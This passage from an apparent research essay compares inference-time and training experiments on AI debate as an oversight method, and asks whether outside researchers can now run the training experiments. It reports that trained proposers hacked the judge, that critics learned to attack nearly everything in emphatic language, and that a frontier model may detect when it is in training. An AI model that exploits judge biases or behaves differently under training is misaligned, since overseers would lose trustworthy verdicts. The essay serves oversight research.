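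| Do honest habits carry over to a frontier model's real work? | Training the frontier model | The rest of its training may strengthen or undo them. |
| Has a frontier model's debate training come close to a global equilibrium, and does its error rate stay low in use? | Training the frontier model | A safety case needs evidence about the system its developer will deploy. |

### What inference-time results are good for

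The best argument for inference-time experiments is that they separate the possible causes of a result. Arcadia Alignment can optimise the proposer, the critic or both using the same set of transcripts. A training run mixes the protocol's effects with those of the learning rate, the batch and the random seed. In the DeepMind comparison, for example, the debate runs used a lower learning rate. Selection also works with closed frontier models as debaters. Debate can be useful without any training, too. People already have to decide whether to accept a model's code, and a critic can help a weak judge when the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

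Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind argue that debate's key benefit emerges during training. In their runs, debate helped mostly by preventing a decline, which tests of the starting model could not have shown. They also tried pairwise comparison, showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred, hoping that the contrast would make the judge harder to fool. In Landesberg's study of unmodified models, direct comparison had greatly improved a judge's choice between two responses. But in the DeepMind training runs, the proposer hacked the judge faster with comparisons than without them. The tasks and judges were different, but a researcher who relied on the inference-time result would have picked the worse training method.

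Inference-time results therefore seem more useful for ruling out weak judges and protocols than for ranking the rest. If a judge favors longer arguments, a model trained on its verdicts will probably learn to exploit that, and a cheap test can reveal the bias before training begins. If two protocols both pass, a small difference between their scores is weak evidence of which will hold up longer under training. This objection doesn't matter to people who only want to check answers today.

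### Whether the boundary is now between open and closed models

In 2024, an outside researcher who wanted to train debaters usually had to use a small model or settle for limited tuning. Tinker now offers reinforcement learning on open-weight models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters, some of which are probably stronger than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. For most entries in the table, then, outside researchers can now run the experiment even if it requires training.

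Outsiders can train one side of a debate at a time on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a closed model, so the questions they can study aren't limited exactly to open models. The questions they still can't study are about a particular frontier model, including its unreleased versions and the rest of its training.

Whether results from open-weight models carry over to those systems is uncertain, but the existing comparison is fairly encouraging. The Tinker critics and the DeepMind critics came from different model families, and one group trained LoRA matrices while the other trained every weight. Both sets of critics learned to attack nearly everything in emphatic language, so this behaviour doesn't seem to be specific to LoRA or to small models.

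The main disagreement, over whether the judge stays reliable, could come from the length of the critics' speeches. The Tinker critics could write up to 768 tokens per speech, which is several hundred words, while the DeepMind critics had at most 150 words. DeepMind's runs without a word limit also went wrong. Repeating the Tinker experiment with a 100-word limit would cost less than $1,000 per run, and if the judge stayed reliable, the two results would largely agree.

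Outsiders can also check the effect of LoRA by repeating a run with full fine-tuning at Together. Kenton and colleagues note that the proposer and critic may interfere with each other's learning when they share weights, and that separate weights would double the memory needed. LoRA makes it easier to train the two separately, because each could have its own small set of added matrices on top of the same fixed model.

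The scale of a laboratory's training run is harder for outside researchers to imitate. Larger runs find rarer tricks, and a frontier model may detect that it is in training when a smaller one doesn't. Laboratories could narrow this gap without releasing weights by publishing transcripts from throughout their debate training. Outside researchers could then show those debates to other model judges or to people and see which of the winning arguments still persuade them.
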